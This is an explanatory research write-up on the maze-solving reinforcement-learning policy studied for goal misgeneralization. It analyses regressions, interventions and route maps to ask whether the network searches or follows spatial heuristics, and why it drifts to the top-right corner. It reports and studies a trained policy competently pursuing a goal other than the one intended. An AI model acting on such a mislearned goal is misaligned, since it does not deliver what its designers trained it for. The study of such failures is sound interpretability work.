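# Spatial heuristics in the cheese-seeking maze policy, and what they imply about search

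## The maze task, the network and three accounts of its behaviour

The cheese-seeking maze policy is a neural network that steers a mouse through a maze in a simple computer game. "Policy" means the trained network itself, a function that takes an image of the maze and returns a probability for each move. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's parameters according to the rewards its actions bring in. The network was rewarded when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always in or near the top-right corner of the maze during training. When experimenters later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*,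 examined the network's internals to find out what determines which destination the mouse heads for.

The mouse's behaviour looks purposeful. It moves through corridors it never encountered in training and often ends somewhere sensible. The network may work out a route to a target, or it may respond to spatial cues that mostly happen to point the right way. Much of the evidence fits either explanation, and understanding why requires a fair amount of background on the maze and the training.

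### The maze

The game belongs to Procgen, a suite of 16 small video games that OpenAI built to measure how well reinforcement learning carries over to unfamiliar levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes a mouse that moves up, down, left or right until it finds the only piece of cheese. A program generates a new maze for every level, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. The game grid is always 25 by 25, with padding around smaller mazes. Walls take up whole squares, so every square is either open or blocked. The mouse starts at the bottom left.

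At each step the policy receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of the whole maze, in which each square is about two and a half pixels wide. It then chooses one of five actions, which are the four moves and doing nothing. The network has 15 outputs because all Procgen games share one set of controls, so several outputs lead to the same action and their probabilities are added together. The game responds to each action deterministically, so once the maze is generated, the only randomness comes from sampling an action from the policy's probabilities.

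The program draws its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024), a paper on visual reasoning, explains step by step. The algorithm starts with every possible wall in place. It picks a wall at random, removes it only if the cells on either side are not yet connected, and repeats this until every cell connects to every other. Because it never removes a wall between cells that are already connected, the finished maze has no loops. Exactly one path without backtracking therefore joins any two squares, and that path is the shortest.

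A mouse in such a maze never has to compare two routes to the same place, which makes the maze easier than a street map in that respect. Only one branch at each fork leads to the cheese, and a mouse that takes another has to turn back. A policy can therefore take the shortest path without comparing path lengths, so a correct turn doesn't show that it compared them.

We learn even less from the policy reaching the cheese. To measure what a policy can score without seeing the maze, Cobbe and colleagues trained one on the original game with its view masked out. They put that score at 4 points out of a possible 10, which means finding the cheese in roughly four levels out of ten.

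### Training, and what went wrong with it

In the original game, the cheese can lie anywhere. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, each with a different limit on how far the cheese could be from the top-right corner. For network *n*, the program put the cheese on a random open square among the top-right *n* by *n* squares. Each network trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points, the only reward, and ended the episode. In a sister version of the game, with a yellow line in place of the cheese, an episode also ends if the agent hasn't reached the line after 500 steps, according to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

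The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which lets the current policy play, compares the rewards with a running forecast of them, and shifts the parameters to make moves that turned out better than forecast more probable. A cap limits how much any one update can gain by changing those probabilities. PPO also discounts future rewards. Here, a reward *t* steps ahead counts for 0.999 to the power *t* of its value, so earlier rewards count slightly more than later ones.

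Most of the research on the policy's internals concerns network 5, and the number makes a difference. For network 1 the cheese always sat on the corner square itself. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" then earned exactly the same reward, and training could not tell them apart. For network 5 they came apart a little. The cheese could lie on any open square of a 5 by 5 region, and a mouse that made for the extreme corner and stayed there would often have missed it. Two neighbouring squares of that region may even hang on different branches of the maze, so now and then the training levels required an early choice. Still, over much of the journey, heading for the top right would usually have served well enough. (Mazes no wider than five squares are an exception, since the region covers them entirely.)

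Langosco and colleagues called this failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system in a new situation competently pursues something other than the goal the training reward was meant to teach. They distinguished it from a capability failure, in which the system bumps into walls or wanders about. In their test, the cheese had a fixed place during training, and when it was moved, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Network 5 is less consistent, reaching the cheese in many mazes and passing it by in others. The 15 networks also differ in how readily they go to the cheese instead of the corner.

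The paper also formally defines goal misgeneralization, a term that is easy to read too much into. For the path τ that a policy follows in a new environment, p_agt(τ) is the probability that an agent pursuing some reward function would follow τ, averaged over many possible reward functions. p_dev(τ) is the corresponding probability for a "device", a fixed rule from observation to action, averaged over many such rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ).

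Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The resulting probability that a path belonged to an agent was 0.9999 for paths that ran straight to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorised route.

This test does not examine the policy's internal workings. The devices in the grid experiment responded only to the kind of cell directly in front of them, so a rule that uses the whole maze could well pass for an agent without planning anything. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, in which a model learns an optimization process of its own, and that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Saying that the maze policy misgeneralizes its goal therefore describes its behaviour without explaining the process that produces it.

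### The network

The policy has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and computes how strongly each patch matches each filter. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, laid out like a coarse map of the image. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 numbers in all. Because the same filter applies at every position, a pattern that activates a channel on the left of the maze also activates it on the right.

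Each filter covers only a small patch, so information spreads slowly. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a March 2023 post that preceded the same team's paper of that name, points out that the layers can pass information along only one square of the channel grid at a time. Cheese in the top-left corner of the image therefore affects only a limited part of the halfway channels. Dense layers, in which every output can draw on every input, come only at the end, where the network splits into an actor and a critic that share all the earlier layers. The actor gives the probabilities of the moves and is the only part that controls the mouse, while the critic supplies the forecast of reward that PPO needs.

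The network uses a version of IMPALA, an older architecture for game-playing, without its recurrent part. The policy therefore has no memory and computes its action probabilities at each step from the current image alone. It cannot work out a route at the start of the maze and then follow it. If it searches at all, it has to do so within a single pass through its layers, and repeat the search at every step. The lack of memory is not much of a handicap in this game, since the whole maze is always in view, and Cobbe and colleagues found that policies without memory did about as well on Procgen as policies with it.

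### The decision square and the two distances

Since the maze has no loops, the paths from the mouse's starting square to the cheese and to the top-right corner never meet again once they split. The square where they split is called the decision square. Mini and colleagues built their analysis of behaviour around it because going for the cheese and going for the corner require different moves there. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so reaching the cheese doesn't show which goal the mouse prefers. In some mazes that do have one, the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner.

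The most obvious factor that might affect the choice is the distance to the cheese, which can be measured in two ways. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two squares, √(Δx² + Δy²), where Δx and Δy count the columns and rows between them. It ignores walls. The path distance is the number of steps along the corridors. It is never smaller than the Euclidean distance, and in a winding maze it can be many times larger.

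Suppose the cheese is 2 squares from decision square A in a straight line, but it is behind a wall and the path to it takes 14 steps. At decision square B, the cheese is at the end of a straight corridor, 8 squares away by either measure. A policy that used only straight-line distance would be more likely to go to the cheese from A, whereas one that used only path distance would be more likely to do so from B.

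In theory, reinforcement learning favours the second rule, because discounted reward depends on the number of steps and not on straight-line distance. With the discount used in training, 10 points are worth about 9.86 at a distance of 14 steps and about 9.92 at 8 steps, so the incentive to prefer a shorter path is small. Because there is no such incentive for straight-line distance, its effect on the policy attracted attention when Mini and colleagues reported it. Both distances predict the policy's choices, and the evidence for path distance is stronger, so the data do not support the common summary that the policy tracks straight-line distance *instead of* path distance.

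A rule can also depend on both distances. Suppose the cheese loses *a* units of attraction for each square of straight-line distance and *b* units for each step of path. The loss is then 2*a* + 14*b* at A and 8*a* + 8*b* at B. The cheese attracts more strongly at A if *a* is larger, more strongly at B if *b* is larger, and equally if they are the same. So straight-line distance may still considerably influence a mouse that prefers the cheese at B.

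### Three accounts

The simplest account is that the policy consists only of spatial heuristics. A spatial heuristic is a rule that picks a move from simple spatial cues, such as nearness or direction, without working out a route. Two examples are "keep to the branch that leads up and right" and "turn towards cheese when it is close". *Exploring shard like behavior* is close to this account. Its hypothesis draws on shard theory, which models a trained system as a collection of influences on decisions that different situations activate, and it proposes that cheese affects the mouse only within a certain area around it. The account has to explain how such rules cope with walls. At junction A, a mouse that only moved towards the cheese would get stuck against the wall, so the cues must also include something about the corridors.

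On the second account, the policy represents a target and approaches it without search. A represented target is internal activity that tracks a location and that, when altered, redirects behaviour toward another location. Activity that tracks the cheese without affecting the mouse's movements would not qualify, and a change that merely disrupts those movements would not show a target. The definition is still modest, because layers close to the image will follow the cheese almost automatically, much as the yellow pixels do. Finding a represented target becomes interesting only deeper in the network, where the eleven cheese-tracking channels are.

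It also leaves open what kind of state the activity is. In a comment on the March 2023 post, a reader asked why such a channel should be called part of a motivation to seek cheese, when it might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers answered that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to the place where the cheese normally is. This dispute doesn't need to be settled to decide whether the network searches, since a system could use a record of the cheese's position whether or not it searches.

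The third account adds search, which is computation that generates possible routes or action sequences and selects among them by whether they reach a target. A textbook version would extend paths from the mouse's square in every open direction, one step at a time, drop those that run into dead ends, and take the first move of the path that reaches the cheese. A maze without loops makes this easier because only one path can succeed, so there are no successful paths to compare. A convolutional network of this depth may or may not have the capacity to do this.

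The first two accounts are hard to separate in practice, because a rule about nearness to the cheese requires some information about where the cheese is. Different accounts can also hold in different mazes, or in different parts of one maze. For example, a policy might move up and right by default until the cheese is within a certain range, and only then use a representation of the cheese's location to navigate.

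Choosing a destination and finding a route to it are separate problems, and this distinction is more important for interpreting the experiments. The two distances are mainly relevant to the choice of destination. A policy could choose the cheese at junction A simply because it looks close, then use a proper search to find all 14 steps of the corridor. Another could match the result of a discounted-reward calculation by choosing the cheese at B, but do so because its filters respond to long open corridors, without computing a route.

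## Which distances predict the choice at a junction

At a decision square, the mouse must choose between two branches. Path distance is the natural baseline for predicting its choice, because the training discount depends only on the number of steps. With γ = 0.999 per step, a reward *d* steps away counts for γ^*d* of its full value. If the policy had learned only the training incentives, straight-line distance would not affect its choice.

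Path distance would hardly matter either to a mouse that pursued only reward. Reaching the corner earns no reward, and cheese 100 steps away is still worth about 9 of its 10 points, so such a mouse would take the branch to the cheese at every decision square, however long the walk. Any effect of path distance on where the mouse ends up therefore shows that something other than reward is leading it away from the cheese, unless it gets lost more often on long routes.

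Suppose, then, that the mouse values both destinations, the cheese at *V* and the corner at *W*, and discounts both by the number of steps. If the cheese is *d* steps from the decision square and the corner is *D* steps from it, the mouse goes for the cheese when

*V* × γ^*d* > *W* × γ^*D*, or equivalently ln(*V*/*W*) > (*d* − *D*) × ln(1/γ).

With γ at 0.999, ln(1/γ) is about 0.001, so ten extra steps to the cheese would change this mouse's choice only if the two discounted values were already within about 1% of each other. A strong effect of path distance would suggest that the mouse discounts far more steeply than training did, or that path distance affects it for some reason other than discounting. The formula doesn't include straight-line distance, but it does imply that a longer walk to the corner makes the cheese more attractive by comparison.

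### The first regression

The March 2023 post contained the first statistical test. After watching videos of the mouse, the researchers guessed that three distances mattered: from the decision square to the cheese, from the decision square to the corner, and from the cheese to the corner. They turned these guesses into 11 measurements of a maze and fitted a logistic regression, a formula that uses such measurements to estimate the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese.

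The formula multiplies each measurement by a coefficient, adds the products to a constant to get a score *z*, and converts the score into the probability 1/(1 + e^−*z*). A negative coefficient on a distance means the mouse reaches the cheese less often as that distance grows, provided the other measurements stay the same. The researchers also put an L1 penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which pushes a coefficient to exactly zero if its measurement adds too little to the fit.

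The researchers fitted the formula to 8,000 randomly chosen mazes and tested it on another 2,000. They kept the four measurements whose removal noticeably lowered test accuracy, and the formula using those four predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3% of the test mazes. The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of them, so predicting "cheese" every time would be right 69.1% of the time. The 83.3% may be slightly too high because the researchers used test accuracy to select the measurements, but that effect is much too small to explain the 14.2-point difference.

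The coefficient largest in magnitude was −2.786, for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, which reflects the mouse's tendency to head for that corner. The coefficient for the path distance from the decision square to the cheese was −1.084, and the coefficient for the straight-line distance between the same two squares was −0.623. So the mouse seemed more drawn to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after controlling for path distance.

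The researchers had predicted this. Before the project began, its supervisor, Alexander Turner, had proposed a single behavioural experiment to test whether straight-line distance to the cheese mattered after controlling for path distance. The team based the prediction on shard theory. In training, the mouse almost never had to choose between the cheese and the corner until it was inside the 5 by 5 region, where the cheese was usually close by both measures. Training could therefore have strengthened a tendency to go for nearby cheese without determining which distance mattered.

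The advance prediction deserves some credit, because with 11 measurements it would have been easy to find a pattern first and a reason for it afterwards. But the prediction would also have come true if some other feature of the maze, correlated with straight-line distance, had produced the pattern.

The remaining coefficient, for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5 by 5 region, was +1.326. This implied that the mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the decision square was further from that region. The researchers had expected the opposite and wrote that they were confused. A reader warned them against interpreting the coefficients of correlated measurements, since even the signs can mislead. They accepted this for the +1.326 coefficient, which they came to regard as a statistical artefact, but defended the other three.

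The puzzling coefficient may also reflect the direction of the cheese. If the cheese's distances from the corner and from the decision square are held fixed, the decision square is furthest from the corner when the cheese lies directly between the two. Going towards the cheese then also means going roughly towards the top right, so we would expect a positive coefficient if the mouse prefers cheese in that direction. None of the 11 measurements records direction itself, so the regression could only pick up this preference indirectly.

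### From eleven measurements to three

For their paper, Mini and colleagues did a more careful analysis, running network 5 once in each of 10,000 randomly chosen mazes. They discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 region, where it would probably be only a few steps from the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs, so a useful prediction had to be right more often than that.

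They first tried each measurement on its own. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right region gave an accuracy of 77.5%, and the distance to the corner square itself gave 77.3%. The straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese gave 76.1%, slightly better than the path distance at 75.4%. The path distances from the cheese to the region and to the corner gave 73.5% and 73.2%. All the distances from the decision square to the corner or the region did slightly worse than the baseline.

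When the formula includes only one of the two distances, the effect measured for that distance also includes any effect of the other. These figures could therefore suggest that the mouse goes by straight-line distance even if it doesn't. Separating the two effects requires including both distances in the same formula.

Mini and colleagues put all six useful measurements into one regression, which predicted the choice correctly in 84.1% of mazes. They repeated the regression with 2,000 random splits of the data into training and test mazes. Only three coefficients kept the same sign throughout, and they were for the three measurements the team had defended earlier: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the path and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese.

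The paper's table of this regression gives the coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese as +0.523, which would mean that the mouse prefers cheese that is further away. This is almost certainly a misprint. When the team first put the analysis online, the coefficient was −0.523, and every other number in the table was the same. A positive value would also contradict the paper's statement that this coefficient never changed sign, since it is negative when the distance is the only measurement in the regression.

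With only the three stable measurements, accuracy fell to 82.4%. That is still more than a third fewer errors than always predicting "cheese". The coefficients were −1.405 for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, −0.577 for the path distance from the decision square to the cheese, and −0.516 for the straight-line distance between those two squares. The constant was 1.355.

We can't turn these coefficients into probabilities, such as how much less likely the mouse is to reach the cheese for every ten extra steps, because we don't know what units the distances were in. All the cheese in this sample was at least 5 squares from the corner, so if the distances were plain counts of squares, the first coefficient alone would contribute −7 or less to the score, and the formula would put the chance of reaching the cheese at about one in a thousand at best. The mouse reached it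 in most mazes, so the researchers must have rescaled the distances. They may have standardised them, expressing each as a number of standard deviations from its average, but Mini and colleagues don't state this. Only the signs of the coefficients are safe to interpret, and the researchers themselves advise against relying on the sizes.

### Two distances that rise and fall together

The reader's warning applies most to the two distances between the decision square and the cheese. Cheese that is far away along the corridors is usually far away in a straight line too. Across the 5,239 mazes, the correlation between the two distances was 0.886, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. A regression can separate their effects only by using the relatively few mazes where one distance is long and the other is short, such as when the cheese is behind a wall.

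The variance inflation factor shows how much a measurement's correlation with the others increases the variance of its coefficient, meaning how much the coefficient would vary from one sample of mazes to another. For two measurements with correlation *r*, it equals 1/(1 − *r*²). This formula comes from linear regression and is only approximate for logistic regression. The two distances have a correlation of 0.886, so the factor is about 4.65. The standard error, the usual margin of uncertainty, grows by the square root of this, so it is a little more than twice what it would be if the distances were uncorrelated. The 5,239 mazes therefore give about as much information about the separate effect of either distance as 1,100 mazes would without the correlation.

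The researchers calculated factors of 4.64 and 4.66 for the two distances in the three-measurement regression, both above the warning level of 4. The distance from the cheese to the corner had a factor of only 1.05, so the problem doesn't affect its coefficient. It does affect that coefficient in the six-measurement regression, where the straight-line distances to the corner and to the region around it both had factors of about 108 because they are almost the same measurement.

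The path distance and the straight-line distance to the cheese provide overlapping information about the choice. Mini and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.9% without the path distance, and to 81.7% without the straight-line distance. The only other measurement, the distance from the cheese to the corner, reached 77.3% on its own. The two distances to the cheese therefore add about 5 percentage points together, and most of that gain remains when either one is missing. Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner lowered accuracy more than removing either of them, to 75.9%.

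The gap between 81.9% and 81.7% is too small to rank the two distances. It amounts to about ten mazes out of 5,239.

The researchers responded to the warning about correlated measurements by pointing to the stable signs. Besides the 2,000 random divisions, they ran regressions on 200 random selections from the six measurements, and the coefficients for both distances to the cheese were negative every time. This is only partly reassuring. Each division used 80% of the mazes for fitting, so any two shared about four fifths of their fitting mazes. If the sample favoured straight-line distance by chance, nearly all the divisions would have favoured it too. The random selections are also a weaker test than they look, because only those containing both distances could have revealed a problem. When a selection included only one, that distance stood in for the other and its coefficient was bound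 to be negative.

In a second batch of 10,000 runs, the team reproduced the general pattern, including which measurements predicted best and which changed sign. But this time, removing the straight-line distance to the cheese from the three-measurement regression did not reduce accuracy. They called this their biggest source of doubt about the effect. The effect failed its only test on new data for this network, but this doesn't refute it, because removing the distance had lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points in the first batch, and a difference that small could easily disappear by chance.

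The researchers accordingly became more cautious about the straight-line effect. The March 2023 post had presented it among the main results. In the follow-up analysis, the team described the evidence for it as weak but suggestive, and Turner wished the post had given it less prominence. In the paper's main text, Mini and colleagues interpret the effect as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it. In the appendix, however, they are strongly confident only that path distance influences the choice, and they suspect that straight-line distance does too.

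### The same regression on thirteen networks

Mini and colleagues also fitted the same three measurements to other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with a different region for the cheese. They used about 550 mazes for each of networks 3 to 15, and left out networks 1 and 2, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 region.

| Network | Cheese to corner, straight line | Decision square to cheese, straight line | Decision square to cheese, path |
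|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.935 | 0.000 | −0.681 |
| 4 | −1.438 | −0.476 | −0.276 |
| 5 | −1.278 | −0.745 | −0.348 |
| 6 | −1.361 | −0.324 | −1.606 |
| 7 | −1.670 | −0.208 | −1.087 |
| 8 | −1.833 | −0.606 | −0.759 |
| 9 | −1.943 | −0.112 | −0.933 |
| 10 | −2.075 | −0.040 | −1.051 |
| 11 | −1.212 | 0.000 | −1.102 |
| 12 | −1.732 | 0.000 | −0.860 |
| 13 | −2.286 | −0.045 | −1.002 |
| 14 | −1.394 | +0.150 | −0.743 |
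| 15 | −1.726 | −0.402 | −0.663 |

The coefficient for path distance is negative in all 13 networks. The coefficient for straight-line distance is negative in nine, though it is close to zero in two of those, networks 10 and 13. It is positive in network 14 and zero in networks 3, 11 and 12, which means that straight-line distance added too little in those three to overcome the penalty.

Nearly all the internal research concentrates on network 5, which is unusual. The coefficient for straight-line distance is larger than the one for path distance only in networks 4 and 5. Someone who had started with network 11 or 12 would have had little reason to discuss straight-line distance.

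Even for network 5, the balance between the two distances depends on the sample. With 5,239 mazes, the coefficients were −0.577 for the path and −0.516 for the straight line. With about 550, they were −0.348 and −0.745. Both pairs add up to −1.093. The match to three decimals must be luck, but when measurements are correlated, the data typically determine their combined effect fairly well and leave its division between them uncertain. The table uses a tenth of the mazes, so its standard errors are about three times as large as in the main analysis, and the differences between networks mean little.

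Taken together, the 13 networks give straight-line distance some support. Of the ten nonzero coefficients, nine are negative. If there were no true effect and each sign were equally likely to be positive or negative, nine or more would be negative about once in a hundred times. Chance alone is therefore not a very good explanation of the straight-line effect. Systematic error would be a better one, because a regression that leaves out an important variable can be wrong in the same direction across many networks.

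### Other ways to get a straight-line effect

Such an error could most obviously come from features of the maze that the three measurements leave out. The researchers knew that other measurements improved the prediction. For example, adding the path distance from the cheese to the corner raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, which is more than either distance to the cheese adds when the other is present. They were reluctant to interpret this measurement because its coefficient was positive (1.099), although it is negative when the measurement is used alone. They could think of no intuitive mechanism for the effect.

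The layout of the maze suggests an explanation for the positive coefficient. Because the maze has no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner must pass through the decision square, so its length is the distance from the cheese to that square plus the distance from that square to the corner. The regression already included the first distance, so adding the length of the whole path amounted to adding the second. On this reading, the positive coefficient means that the mouse goes for the cheese more often when the corner is more steps away from the decision square. A mouse that valued both destinations and discounted them by path distance, as in the formula at the start of this section, would do the same.

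The data don't establish this. When the researchers added the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region, its coefficient was 1.239, and the coefficient for the path from the cheese to the corner dropped to 0.038. A long path to the corner, a long straight-line distance to it and cheese in its direction often occur in the same mazes, so these regressions can't show which of them affects the mouse's choice.

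However, the two added features do provide a check on the effect of straight-line distance to the cheese. The coefficient for that distance went from −0.516 to −0.515 with the first feature added and to −0.419 with both. If the effect comes from an omitted feature, these two account for at most a small part of it.

How much the route winds may also matter. When two routes have the same number of steps, the one whose cheese is closer in a straight line has to bend more, and it may pass more side branches where the mouse can take a wrong turn. This would make the mouse *less* likely to reach cheese that is close in a straight line. Leaving out the bends should therefore, if anything, hide an effect of straight-line distance rather than create one.

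A more serious worry is that in a logistic regression, every additional step lowers the score by the same amount. For the mouse, the difference between 2 and 6 steps may matter a great deal, while the difference between 42 and 46 may hardly matter at all. Straight-line distance follows a similar pattern. It grows almost as fast as path distance over the first few steps and then falls behind, because long paths wind and the maze has edges. If the effect of path distance levels off, then in a regression that contains both distances, straight-line distance could account for the levelling off. It would then get a negative coefficient even if it had no effect on the mouse's choice. Adding the logarithm of path distance to the regression would be a simple way to test how much of the straight-line effect remains.

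Some of the apparent effect of path distance could also come from random moves after the mouse has made its choice, without path distance influencing that choice. The regressions predict whether the mouse reached the cheese in a single run, and the game draws every move in a run at random from the policy's probabilities, so the outcome depends only partly on what happens at the decision square. A mouse that has chosen the cheese and has a 98% chance of making the right move at each step would complete an 8-step route without a mistake 85% of the time and a 14-step route 75% of the time. The real difference would be smaller because the mouse can often correct a mistake.

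Random moves could also contribute to the straight-line effect. A mouse that strays from its route might be more likely to come back if the cheese is close in a straight line. That would be a real response to straight-line distance, but it would happen in the corridors beyond the decision square. The randomness also adds noise, which makes a weak effect harder to detect. The researchers suspected that the effect would have been clearer if they had analysed the policy's preferences among the moves around the decision square instead of counting how often the mouse reached the cheese.

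### Changing the walls and leaving the cheese in place

Some evidence for path distance comes from an experiment, which avoids most of these difficulties. Mini and colleagues show two mazes with the same straight-line distances between the decision square, the cheese and the corner. Only the length of the walk from the decision square to the cheese differs. The policy favours the branch to the cheese when the walk is short, but is far less likely to take it when the walk is long.

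The researchers edited the walls of large mazes by hand to make pairs with the same straight-line distance to the cheese but different path lengths. They reported that a longer path reliably made a move towards the cheese less probable. Correlation between the two distances can't explain this result, because the straight-line distance is the same in both mazes. Random moves later in the route can't explain it either, because the researchers read the probability of the first move towards the cheese directly from the policy at the decision square.

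The researchers chose the mazes themselves and didn't report how many they edited or how often the edit worked. Moving walls also changes more than the number of steps. A longer route has more bends and may start with a different-looking stretch of corridor, and the policy might respond to these differences rather than to path length. So the pair shows only that the layout of the corridors affects the choice when the straight-line distances don't change, which is enough to rule out a policy that depends on straight-line distance alone.

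A matching experiment for straight-line distance is harder to set up. Bringing the cheese closer in a straight line without shortening the walk requires moving the cheese and then bending the corridor to keep the walk the same length. Moving the cheese usually also changes its distance from the corner, which predicts the outcome better than anything else. The only way to keep that distance fixed is to move the cheese along an arc centred on the corner, and few squares on a grid lie on such an arc. The team tried some edits of this kind and described their experience as mixed and limited, with results that were often suggestive but hard to interpret.

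Both distances predict the mouse's choice, but the evidence for path distance is stronger. Path distance has a negative coefficient in every network the researchers tested, and changing it by hand changes the policy's preferred move. The evidence for a straight-line effect is a correlation that disappeared in one new sample and could partly reflect a levelling-off in the effect of path distance. The straight-line effect may still be real, and whether it would then count against search is a separate question. But a description of this policy that mentions only straight-line distance leaves out the better-supported influence.

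## The pull toward the top-right corner

When the mouse doesn't go to the cheese, it usually heads for the top-right region, but it often stops before the corner. In a follow-up to the March 2023 post, Turner shows a maze in which the mouse skips the cheese and settles in a dead end below the corner. Mini and colleagues had expected to find one goal for the cheese and another for the corner, and at first treated such mazes as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the policy's goals are richer than "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right".

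A single run is a poor guide to where the mouse is heading, because the game draws each move at random. The researchers therefore placed the mouse on every open square in turn, ran the network on each image and drew an arrow on the square. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. If the network gives right 0.7, left 0.1, up 0.03 and down 0.07, the arrow points 0.6 to the right and 0.04 down. The mouse tends to follow the arrows and to stay where they converge. (A missing arrow is ambiguous, since the mouse may be standing still or may be equally likely to go either way.)

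In one of Turner's mazes, the arrows in the right-most column point down, away from the top-right corner. Neither a goal of reaching that corner nor a preference for moving up explains this.

Training may partly explain the pull. For network 5, the corner was only one of many squares where the cheese could be, and the mouse never spent time in the top-right region without cheese there. Training therefore never rewarded or discouraged any behaviour in a top-right region without cheese, so the mouse could do almost anything there.

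### A place, a direction or a habit

The mouse may be heading for a place, it may prefer certain directions, or it may be repeating moves that brought reward in similar surroundings. Langosco and colleagues describe the maze policy as having learned a location. They contrast it with an agent they trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When they let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right all 114 times it reached it. It had learned a direction, since an agent looking for the wall would have stopped.

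They report no comparable test for the maze, where it is harder to tell whether the mouse is heading for the top-right corner or just prefers moving up and right. The corner is above or to the right of every other square, so both would mostly produce the same moves. If the mouse does head for a place, that place can't be a fixed position in the image, because the padding around smaller mazes puts their corners at different positions, and the network was trained on all of these.

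The idea of a habit comes from an argument in the comments on the March 2023 post. One researcher pointed out that going to the 5 by 5 region doesn't maximise reward, because the mouse still has to find the cheese there. If training selected whichever goal earned the most reward, network 5 would go to the cheese wherever it was. The researcher concluded that the network had learned several goals, which different situations activate more or less strongly. A reader replied that hardly anyone holds such an extreme view of selection, since it would predict that training selects a network that memorised its training levels.

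The reply weakens the argument as a refutation of other people's views, but the observation about network 5 still holds. Training produced the network's pull toward the corner even though it wasn't necessary. If the pull is a habit, the mouse's behaviour should depend on how closely a situation resembles training, and we can check this using the position of the cheese.

### Cheese near the corner and cheese far from it

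The regressions had already identified the distance from the cheese to the corner as the best single predictor of whether the mouse reaches the cheese. One of the researchers then plotted how often the mouse found the cheese in 10,000 random mazes with a decision square, against the cheese's horizontal and vertical offset from the corner. As expected, the mouse always found the cheese when it was in the top-right 5 by 5 patch. Its success rate declined clearly, but not linearly, as the cheese got further from the corner.

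The researcher also grouped the offsets into patches of 5 by 5 squares to get more mazes in each. The smallest patch still had only 35 mazes, so a success rate near one half would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Maze size is a bigger problem, because only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner, and they also have longer routes with more places to go wrong. The researcher noted that the plot is not direct evidence of a causal effect.

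Position can affect the policy's behavior even though convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, because the dense layers at the end of the network have separate weights for each position. The same activity can therefore affect the mouse's move differently depending on where in the grid it occurs.

Mini and colleagues illustrate the effect with two mazes. In one, the cheese is near the top-right corner, and the mouse makes a four-square detour on its way there to get it. In the other, the cheese is further from the corner and only two squares off the mouse's route, both in steps and in a straight line, but the mouse doesn't go to it. They also show a maze in which the mouse gets within three squares of the cheese and then goes to the corner.

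The researchers interpret these results to mean that cheese influences the policy more when it is near the corner, where the policy already tends to go. Alternatively, the policy may be less competent farther from the region where it was trained to find cheese, so that it fails to reach distant cheese even when nothing else attracts it.

The pair of mazes favours the first reading. A two-square detour takes hardly any skill, and the mouse is finding its way through the rest of the maze. But the researchers chose these mazes as an illustration, and competence can fail in a subtler way. The network may navigate well but still make poor use of its information about cheese in places where cheese never appeared during training. The two readings are then hard to tell apart, because a network that gives the cheese less weight in those places would make the same moves as one that uses the information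 less well.

The two explanations differ on what the mouse does when it misses the cheese. A mouse that prefers the corner should go there, whereas one that has lost its way should wander or get stuck. The plot of 10,000 mazes counts both outcomes as failures to find the cheese. Recording where the failed runs ended at each offset would show how much of the decline comes from preference.

### Mapping the routes the policy favours

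The pull is also visible when no cheese competes with it. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and measured how readily the policy would walk from the start to each square. The probability that the mouse takes the direct path without a mistake understates this for distant squares, because it is the product of the probabilities of all the moves and so shrinks with every step. If each move has a probability of 0.9, the mouse completes a 10-step path 35% of the time and a 40-step path only 1.5% of the time, even though it is equally reliable at each step.

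To correct for length, the researchers took the geometric mean of the probabilities. For a path of *t* steps, in which π(a_i | s_i) is the probability the policy gives to the correct move at step *i*, the normalized path probability is

P = (π(a_0 | s_0) × π(a_1 | s_1) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1}))^(1/*t*).

Both paths in the example now score 0.9. When the researchers coloured each square by its score, the high values lay on and around the path from the bottom left to the top right, and squares further away often scored lower.

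The colours show a score averaged over the whole path, which is easy to misread as the probability that the mouse will reach the end. Suppose a 20-step path has one junction where the policy gives the required turn a probability of 0.01, and every other move has a probability of 0.99. The mouse will almost never complete this path, yet its score is 0.79. If the path were 40 steps long with the same junction, the score would be 0.88, because one unlikely move lowers the average less on a longer path.

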